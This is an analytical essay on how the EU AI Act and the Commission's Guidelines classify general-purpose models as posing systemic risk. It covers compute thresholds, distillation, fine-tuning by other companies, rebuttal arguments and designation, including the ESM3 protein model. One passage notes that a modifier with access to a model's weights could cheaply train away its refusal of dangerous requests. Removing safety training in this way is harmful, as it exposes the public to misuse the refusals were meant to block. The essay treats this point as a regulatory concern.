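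Suppose a provider trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier table, generated one trillion of those tokens, which the provider keeps private. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the teacher's parameters aren't being updated, so the teacher's tokens add 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

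The cumulative total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the 10^25 threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher does not count toward it. If it did, the student would be far above the threshold. With that compute excluded, the teacher could generate more than 11 trillion of the student's 15 trillion tokens before the total reached the threshold.

In another form of distillation, the teacher supplies probabilities for existing tokens instead of writing new text. To do this for all 15 trillion tokens, it would have to process every one of them, which would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission does not mention this case, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. On that reading, an 8-billion-parameter model would enter the upper class mainly because of the compute its teacher used.

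Leaving out the teacher's training is a problem because the class is meant to follow capability. The student's ability comes partly from that training, so its own compute understates what it can do. Two students with the same compute could differ greatly in capability because one had a better teacher. A student of this year's best model might outperform an older model trained from scratch with more than 10^25 FLOP, yet only the older model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

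Counting the teacher's training in full would cause a different error, because every small student of a large model would enter the upper class, including many that are much weaker than their teachers. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's compute ends up as ability in the student. A student's provider may not even know the teacher's compute if it bought access to another company's model. The Act's wording also gives some support for excluding the teacher's training. It measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, and a small student usually falls short of its teacher, so a student can be highly capable and still not belong in the class. This defence is weaker for a specialised student, which could match its teacher in the one field where the danger lies.

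### One model for its whole life

Developers usually keep changing a model after its release, correcting faults, adding skills and bringing out new versions, sometimes under new names. The European Commission treats all of these versions as one model. Its "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, notes that the compute test for a new model applies only to companies other than the original provider.

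The provider therefore keeps one set of documentation up to date instead of starting again with each version. For a systemic-risk model, it must also keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's lifecycle. This is sensible for such models because a provider can't escape its duties by calling a major upgrade minor, and a change in ability should show up in the next assessment.

Compute used after deployment also counts. Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells providers to monitor compute over the entire lifecycle. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would cross the threshold after another 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, even if customers had already been using it for a year.

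The rule also affects the August 2027 deadline, which the Commission applies to the whole lifecycle of models released before August 2025. A provider could substantially improve such a model in 2026 and keep the later deadline if it did not start a new large pre-training run.

Distillation is hard to fit into this scheme. The 8-billion-parameter student has its own large pre-training run, so it is probably a separate model. But a provider can also make a smaller model by cutting parameters out of a large one and briefly using distillation to repair the damage. That looks like further development of the original, in which case the smaller version would share its legal status. The European Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, so it reads "model" broadly. It does not explain how much new training a student needs before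 it has its own lifecycle.

### When someone else changes the model

A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, meaning anyone other than the original provider who changes the model. Under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. Sun and colleagues trace the uncertainty to the lack of a definition of an AI model, which leaves it unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all.

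In the European Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

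The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. When a modifier trains all the parameters, their number cancels out, and the modifier crosses the threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the original provider. For any of the three hypothetical dense models, that would be more than 5 trillion tokens. The Commission gives no evidence for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half.

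The fallback thresholds can be much lower. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a modifier who cannot estimate that total must use 3.3 × 10^24, or about 1.4 trillion tokens of training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold drops from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, or about 80 billion tokens. If an original provider keeps its training details secret, customers who modify its model can therefore become providers after much less training.

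A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. It adds its changes to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it used. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, including notification.

The modifier is not always easy to identify, because many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights. The European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the original provider might be responsible for these changes. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later Q&A also mentions operational control over the resulting system.

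The Guidelines leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The company is not a provider under the criterion, because its modification used only 22% of the original compute, and the original provider did not do the extra training. The same can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission also does not explain how to treat a series of companies that each add a little less than a third.

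The European Commission expects few current modifications to meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that whether a change is significant is still assessed case by case. So the AI Office could in principle treat a much smaller modification as significant, though the Guidelines give modifiers little reason to expect it.

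### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The Joint Research Centre also commissioned a study of how to decide whether a modified model counts as new without relying on compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) proposes testing a model before and after a modification and measuring how far its behaviour has changed. The proposal covers original providers as well as other companies, whereas the Commission treats the two differently.

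Their preferred measure is a capability profile. An evaluator runs tests, estimates the model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, and adds up the absolute differences between the old and new levels. If the levels go from 4, 4, 3 and 3 to 5, 4, 3 and 3, the distance is 1. A second modification that raises the third level to 4 brings the distance from the original to 2. Distances add up as long as successive changes do not undo one another, so this measure would detect a series of small modifications that the one-third rule could miss.

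The study also considers comparing the two models' answers question by question. It uses a score called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 60%, the score is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and distinguishes between different wrong answers.

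These measures can disagree. If a modified model gave the same answers as before except on the hardest questions, where it improved sharply, its answers would be very similar overall but its capability level would rise. If it got different questions right but scored the same at every level of difficulty, only its answers would change. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do, and because answer-by-answer comparison depends heavily on which benchmarks the evaluator picks.

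The study acknowledges that a profile of broad domains may barely change when a model improves at only a few specific tasks. If someone fine-tuned a model on the steps for making a pathogen, its general reasoning might stay the same while its risk rose a great deal. Comparing answers one by one on a specialised benchmark would be more likely to detect this. The study suggests adding a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leaves this for later work.

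Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also look at proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, cost and the amount of data. They find no general link between any of these and a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Quantisation, which stores the parameters with less precision to save memory, can change a model's behaviour with almost no training compute, so a compute test would never detect the change.

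The authors propose an experiment to test which proxies work. A regulator would choose a method such as quantisation, apply it at several strengths to several models, and measure the change in each capability profile. If the strength of the modification predicted the change well enough, the regulator could set a threshold for that strength. The authors did not run the experiment, so the study offers a way to test something like the one-third rule but no result yet for or against it. They also set no threshold for any of their measures, because they regard that as a policy choice.

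### Can a cheap modification matter?

The European Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that a model modified with that much compute can be expected to change significantly. This is plausible, but a modifier also needs to know whether a smaller modification leaves the model essentially the same, and the Commission offers no evidence that it does.

Some of the evidence Erben and colleagues present suggests that it does not. In one experiment they describe, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of the original training compute. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, rose from 45% to 68%. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. The experiment used a single benchmark, and small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones, so the result is better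 evidence of a gain in one skill than of a gain in generality.

DeepSeek-R1 is a more important case because reasoning is useful for many tasks. If later training took 20% of the total compute, it used about a quarter as much as the earlier training. If a different company had done the same later training on DeepSeek's base model, its compute would have been below the one-third threshold and the company would not have become a provider under the criterion, even though that training turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

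Modifications that use little compute do not always improve a model much. The research institute AllenAI made Tülu 405B from Meta's Llama model, and one stage of its training taught the model to prefer the more useful of two answers. According to Erben and colleagues, this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They add that such techniques can still improve particular capabilities considerably, including some that are relevant to systemic risk.

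Risk can also rise without any gain in capability. If a provider has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, a modifier with access to the weights can try to train this behaviour away. That should take very little compute, since removing a behaviour is easier than adding one.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and using more compute when the model answers. The last method leaves the weights unchanged, and the Act does not count the compute it uses unless the provider trains a model on those answers.

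The Commission could reply that someone is already responsible for small modifications. It argues that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a modification above the one-third threshold, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones and allow for them in its risk assessment. This division of responsibility is fair when the provider controls access to the model and can stop a harmful modification. A provider that has published the weights can anticipate such modifications but cannot prevent them. If the original model is below 10^25 FLOP, nobody has to assess systemic risk before or after the modification, unless the Commission designates the model.

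## Above 10^25 FLOP: notifying the Commission or contesting the label

A provider that expects its model's total training compute to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission. The model then normally counts as a systemic-risk model. The provider may contest this classification, because the legal test is what the model can do, and compute is only evidence of that.

### The test and the presumption

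Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act does not name the tools. The Commission may specify them in delegated acts but had not done so when it issued the Guidelines. The Commission's research service ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). The Guidelines drew on this work but contain no test of high-impact capability.

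The presumption in Article 51(2) makes up for the missing test for high-impact capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP counts as evidence that a model has these capabilities, but lower compute is not evidence against them. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models would still meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a).

It is less clear whether the provider would have to report this model. *Article 52* requires notification whenever a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which on its face includes this one. The European Commission's Guidelines interpret the duty more narrowly. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, notification is required only when a model's total compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or when someone modifies a model with high-impact capabilities using more than a third of the original compute. On that reading, a provider below the threshold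 could match the leading models without having to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model and designate it.

### Notifying before the model exists

The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider usually learns this before the model meets the condition. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

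The European Commission concludes that providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the total in case later training raises it above the threshold.

Suppose a developer decides on 2 November to train a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, starting on 1 December and running for 90 days. It must notify the Commission by 16 November, before there is a model to test. If the chips run at a steady speed, training passes 10^25 FLOP after about a month. The Commission applies the systemic-risk duties from the moment a model meets the condition, so they would begin around the end of December, two months before the model is finished.

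According to Recital 112, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate which models are coming and lets the provider start talking to officials early. It matters most for open-source models, because the rules are harder to enforce once anyone can download the weights.

The notification can be short. The Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The Guidelines give the example of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Since estimates may be off by 30%, the true total could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the second significant figure means very little. The list of contents does not include test results, so a provider that accepts the label can notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model without reporting anything about what the model can do.

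If the Commission finds that a provider has not notified it of a model above the threshold, it can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties count from when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not postpone them.

### Arguments that can rebut the presumption

Article 52(2) lets a provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification. The provider must show that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks.

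A provider contesting the label would usually argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission accepts that this is enough, because a model without them cannot present systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

The provider should support its case with what it knows about the model's actual or expected abilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, these results will be forecasts. A developer can make them with a scaling analysis, which involves training several small models with increasing amounts of compute, fitting a curve to their scores and extending it to the planned size. Such forecasts are less reliable for particular skills than for average performance.

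The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability. It mentions the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, data preparation, training techniques, the types of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once. These facts help officials judge whether a low forecast is plausible. For example, a provider would need to explain why it expects weak results from a model with a modern architecture, carefully selected data and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

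Safety measures, whether existing or planned, do not count as grounds for contesting the label. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The rule avoids a circular result in which good safeguards remove a model from the class and so end the legal duty to maintain them. The provider can still use the same safeguards to meet its duties under Article 55.

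It is sometimes unclear what counts as a safety measure. A developer might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capability, but it could also treat the removal as a mitigation. For most models the choice would not change the outcome, since a model that matches the leaders in everything except virology is still among the most advanced.

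### The burden of proof

The provider has to produce the evidence. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated and do not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, so a model is still classified as having systemic risk if the provider's evidence is inconclusive.

The Guidelines add that arguments about capability must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that does not appear in Article 52. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms, uses the same wording for companies that contest their status as "gatekeepers". The wording suggests that a provider needs more than a plausible argument that its model is somewhat behind. Because the Guidelines are not binding, a provider could ask the Court to apply only the standard in the AI Act.

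This burden is heavier because the notification may be due before training starts, and Article 52(2) provides for arguments "with" the notification. A developer might expect a strong model, notify without contesting, and then find that the model is weaker than expected. It would by then have real test results, but Article 52 gives it no further occasion to present them. The right to request a reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). The article neither prevents the Commission from considering late evidence nor obliges it to do so.

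### While the Commission decides

Contesting the label does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines' procedure for contesting classification sets a deadline.

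If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model keeps its status, and the provider's duties apply from when the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. They do not end retroactively, so the provider must comply while it waits for a decision, even if its arguments are correct.

After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that they will. The same applies if the information the provider submitted turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the model later on other grounds.

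### A moving definition and a fixed number

Under Article 3(64), the standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the best models. The European Commission expects the level to change as models improve and risks evolve, and does not take the term to mean "a fixed level of capabilities". In its questions and answers, it also links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact.

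The definition does not settle which models count as "the most advanced". The Commission equates high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" the most advanced models, which implies a group, but it does not say whether that group is the best three or the best twenty, or how far behind a model must be to fall outside it. Models also have different strengths, and the Act does not specify whether a model must match the most advanced ones in everything or only in one important field.

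Leading developers may also have unreleased models much stronger than anything they sell, and if those set the standard, few models on the market would meet it. The text gives two reasons to leave unreleased models out. The definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which suggests documented results. It also refers to general-purpose models, which the Act defines to exclude models that developers use only for research before release.

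Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, use the term "moving target problem" for cases where a model loses its systemic-risk status because more advanced models have overtaken it, although its risks and uses have not changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

The compute presumption limits this problem in practice. A model's training compute never goes down, so the law still presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities after newer models overtake it. Its provider would also struggle to argue that the model has fallen behind, because the Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". The moving definition can therefore help the provider of a new model that is weak from the start, but it offers no clear way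 to remove the label from a once-strong model that newer ones have overtaken.

Carey (2025) argues more broadly in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in the Act is mainly a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that the thresholds fail to give developers clear guidance in advance. He also objects that a model is either in the class or out of it, whereas the Act's rules for AI systems have several levels. The criticism about guidance seems wrong for notification, since a developer can compare its compute budget with 10^25 FLOP before training starts. It is fair for rebuttal, because a developer planning a training run cannot know what level of capability would exempt its model. That level depends on what competitors release in the meantime.

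### A late and mediocre model

Suppose that the developer that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in November 2026 will produce a model well behind the leaders. It forecasts that the model will score 50% to 60% on a broad set of tests. The leading models score 80% to 90% on those tests, and scored roughly 50% to 60% two years earlier. These scores are invented, but the situation need not be unusual, because a company with a moderate budget can train a competent model after others have moved well ahead.

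The developer's best argument starts from Article 51. Compute creates only a presumption about capability, and the forecasts contradict that presumption in every field tested. The Act compares the model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission itself accepts that this standard moves. A model at the level of late 2024 does not match the most advanced models of late 2026, so it has no high-impact capabilities and cannot present risks specific to them.

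The developer should also trace the gap to features of the model, since Article 52(2) refers to "specific characteristics". It might show that it used an older architecture or trained mostly on languages with little high-quality text. That would make the low forecast more believable and answer the objection that only the competitors have changed.

The Commission would probably begin its reply with the compute. It has said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this model's compute is three times the threshold. Even at the bottom of the 30% margin, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

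The Commission could then point to the word "exceptionally". Every developer outside the leading group could make the same argument, and if they all succeeded, exemption would become the norm. If the threshold is too low, the Act instead lets the Commission raise it for everyone through a delegated act.

Officials could also question the forecast, because the developer may improve the model after pre-training or connect it to tools that make it more useful. An average across many tests might hide the model's strength in one dangerous field.

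The developer has the better case on what the definition means. If a wide and well-documented gap on every test doesn't rebut the presumption, it is hard to think what would. The Commission's suggestion of a general remedy doesn't really answer this, because a provider cannot make the Commission adopt a delegated act, and Article 52(2) exists for individual models whose training compute is a poor guide to their capabilities.

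The doubts about the forecast are harder to overcome. Before training, the developer can offer only a prediction, and the Commission wants arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question. The developer's chances may therefore depend on how accurate its forecasts were for previous models, and a developer with no such record could fail to prove its case even if it is right about its model.

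The argument for exemption depends as much on when a model is trained as on the model itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took only slightly more compute to train than the November 2026 model, was one of the strongest openly available models of mid-2024. If the November 2026 model had been trained then, it would have been much closer to the leaders, and the argument for exemption would have been weak. The compute presumption applies in both cases, but the model may meet the definition of high-impact capabilities only in the earlier one.

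A developer with a good case against the presumption might still decide not to contest it. It has to meet the duties while it waits for a decision, so it needs staff and procedures for risk assessment either way. If it wins, it must watch for changes that would require another notification. So if few developers contested the presumption, that would be poor evidence that it is accurate.

### Whether capability alone is enough

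Article 51(1) classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of two conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to make capability sufficient, but they argue that the model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from the model to the products built on it. Without this requirement, they argue, a highly advanced model would get the systemic-risk label even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from posing such a risk.

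Recital 111 provides that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities", which treats capability as sufficient. Article 52(2) gives more support to the argument that capability alone is not enough. It allows a provider whose model meets the capability condition to show that the model presents no systemic risks, which would be pointless if capability were always sufficient.

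The Commission's position is somewhere between the two. Under its Guidelines, a model enters the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission writes that such models "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. In a later set of answers, it confirms that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons" than a lack of top capabilities.

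The two readings differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Hacker and colleagues make systemic risk part of the test for the class. Article 51(2) presumes only the capabilities, so on their reading someone would presumably still have to establish the risk. The Commission treats the absence of systemic risk as an exception that the provider must prove, so a doubtful case stays in the class. Article 52(3) fits the Commission's reading better, because it requires the Commission to reject the arguments of a provider that fails to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk.

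The practical difference may be small. The example of near-perfect guardrails would fail because the Guidelines exclude safety measures as a ground for exemption. A better example would be a very capable model that a provider supplies to a single factory on an isolated network, where its risks could hardly spread at scale. Even then, officials might treat the restricted access as a safety measure.

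Much also depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings:

- The type of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with making a biological weapon would qualify if those models gave an attacker considerably more help than older ones do.
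- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Writing text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination and false statements could qualify.

They would prefer a broader definition of systemic risk, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk fits the Act best. That reading agrees with Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. It also explains why Article 51 refers to benchmarks and compute, which would be odd ways to identify an ability as common as writing text.

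That conclusion helps the developer of the mediocre model. If its model gives an attacker no more help than models from two years earlier, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, even if it is serious. If the ability to write text were enough to make a risk specific to those capabilities, the developer would lose this part of the argument, because its model writes text too.

This result is troubling for safety, because a harm does not become less serious when many models can cause it. Hacker and colleagues point out that people have used image models far from the frontier to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rule about which providers have extra duties. Legislators could then limit the duties by compute, measured capability, release date or company size. They could justify the limit on practical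 grounds, such as legal clarity or sparing small firms, without implying that models outside it cannot cause systemic harm.

### What the Commission has published

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date. As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public, nor do any notifications, rebuttals or decisions on them.

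Officials have nevertheless been applying the category. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and discussed their risk assessments with them. The document does not name the models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. The AI Office must therefore have at least a provisional idea of which providers have such models.

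Without published decisions, a developer considering a rebuttal cannot tell how large a gap in capability has persuaded the Commission, or whether any provider has tried. The duty to publish covers only models in the class, so even a complete list would not show why the Commission had exempted a model. The Act also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, which could justify withholding a compute figure or an unreleased benchmark result. That protection less clearly justifies withholding the names of models already on sale.

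## Below 10^25 FLOP: designation by the Commission

Providers do not have to notify the Commission about models below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission has to designate such a model itself to bring it into the systemic-risk class. Article 51(1)(b) lets it decide that a general-purpose model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities, regardless of the model's training compute.

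If a provider fails to report a model above the threshold, its duties apply from when the model met the condition. When the European Commission designates a model under Article 51(1)(b), it counts the duties only from the moment it informs the provider. That seems fair, since the provider could not have known about them earlier.

### How a designation starts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. The panel's independent experts help the AI Office monitor general-purpose models.

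The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds for an alert. The panel may suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU as a whole, or that it meets the conditions for the upper class in Article 51. But Article 52(4), which sets out the designation power, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. The omission probably matters little, because the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative after an alert on the second ground.

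In its alert, the panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give its reasons. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office can then investigate, after telling the board that represents the member states. The alert alone does not classify the model, because the Commission makes that decision after the alert.

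The scientific panel is still new. Its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so outsiders may not learn of one unless it leads to a designation.

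### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must consider seven criteria, which cover three subjects. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) reproduces them in full.

| Point | Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Inputs to development |
| (b) | Quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens | Inputs to development |
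| (c) | Training compute, or a combination of signs such as cost, time and energy | Inputs to development |
| (d) | Types of input and output, including specific ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Mainly capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
| (f) | High impact on the EU market due to reach | Reach |
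| (g) | Number of registered end users | Reach |

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so the Commission could designate a model that is weak on several criteria if it is strong enough on others.

Points (a) to (c) mostly overlap with what the compute threshold already measures. They are still useful below it, because a model trained on unusually good data may be more capable than others trained with the same compute. Point (e) concerns capability directly. A small model distilled from a leading one could be trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP and still score near the top on benchmarks. Designation is the only way to bring such a model into the systemic-risk class without lowering the threshold for everyone.

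The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation, particularly for models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Access to tools depends partly on the product built around a model. Connecting an unchanged model to a web browser and a payment system could therefore strengthen the case for designating it.

Only point (f) contains a number. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption is much weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP, because it settles only one of seven criteria and does not place the model in the upper class. The threshold also counts businesses with access, however little they use the model. An open model that people download without registering might have no registered business users,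 even if thousands of companies run it.

The Commission can change the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. For now, a provider below 10^25 FLOP cannot tell from them whether its model will be designated. Carey's complaint that the Act gives developers too little guidance in advance is much stronger against designation than against the compute threshold.

### Asking for a reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

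If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, for example, the provider could first ask for a reassessment on 1 September. A large fall in the number of users would count as a new reason, and the release of much stronger models might too. A claim that officials misread the original benchmark results would not count, because nothing has changed since the decision. The provider would have to take that argument to the EU's courts.

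Only designated models can leave the systemic-risk class through this procedure. Once a newer generation overtakes a designated model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, its provider can ask the Commission to remove the designation. The provider of an equally outdated model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has no corresponding right, because that model was classified through the presumption.

### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

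Designation is hardest to apply to a model that may be dangerous but may not be general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that EvolutionaryScale, which provides the ESM3 family of models, should have the duties for systemic-risk models. They conclude, however, that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

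A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A user can supply part of the sequence, for example, or keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to propose thousands of variants of a protein before making any in a laboratory, which could help them develop vaccines and treatments.

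ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest. The two larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues give the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks like a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that. For the 98-billion-parameter version, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the reported figure would fit that model if it went through the data a little more than twice.

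The mistake matters because the paper focuses on the smallest version, which an attacker could most easily copy and run. Unless its developer trained it on the same data about 15 times, that version is below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The largest version was trained with about a tenth of the compute needed for the systemic-risk presumption, but its users have to go through the filters. The arguments from open access and compute therefore apply to different models.

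### The evidence of biological risk

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and describe them as subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who argue that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, as well as other researchers who expect AI to help attackers considerably.

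Part of this dispute is about whether modest help at several steps adds up. In an invented example, an attacker with an independent 50% chance of completing each of seven required steps has a 0.5^7, or about 0.8%, chance of succeeding overall. Raising four of those chances to 60% roughly doubles the overall chance to 1.6%, so a tool can matter without greatly improving any single step.

The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics. If getting the materials and a suitable laboratory were nearly impossible for most attackers, doubling their tiny chance of success would still leave it tiny. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that these barriers remain significant and that their model treats them as a single step.

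This evidence is a good reason to test ESM3. But the study did not measure how much help the model gives, so the evidence is a weak basis for a formal finding that ESM3 already has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

### Can a specialised model be general-purpose?

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it could not designate ESM3, even on strong evidence of risk, unless the model met the definition in Article 3(63).

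Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label functions and help a user improve a design over several rounds. Other software can build on its output, so the model easily meets the requirement of being suitable for many downstream products. All three versions also exceed the one-billion-parameter figure in Recital 98.

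ESM3 could count as performing more than one task even though all it does is fill in missing parts of proteins. A language model also does everything through a single operation, predicting the next token, and nobody concludes from this that it has only one task.

A better argument for classifying ESM3 as general-purpose is its similarity to image generators. They produce only pictures, yet the Commission accepts that they may be general-purpose because pictures have many uses. Proteins also have many uses, including in medicine, farming and industry, so it is not obvious why a model that generates them should be treated differently.

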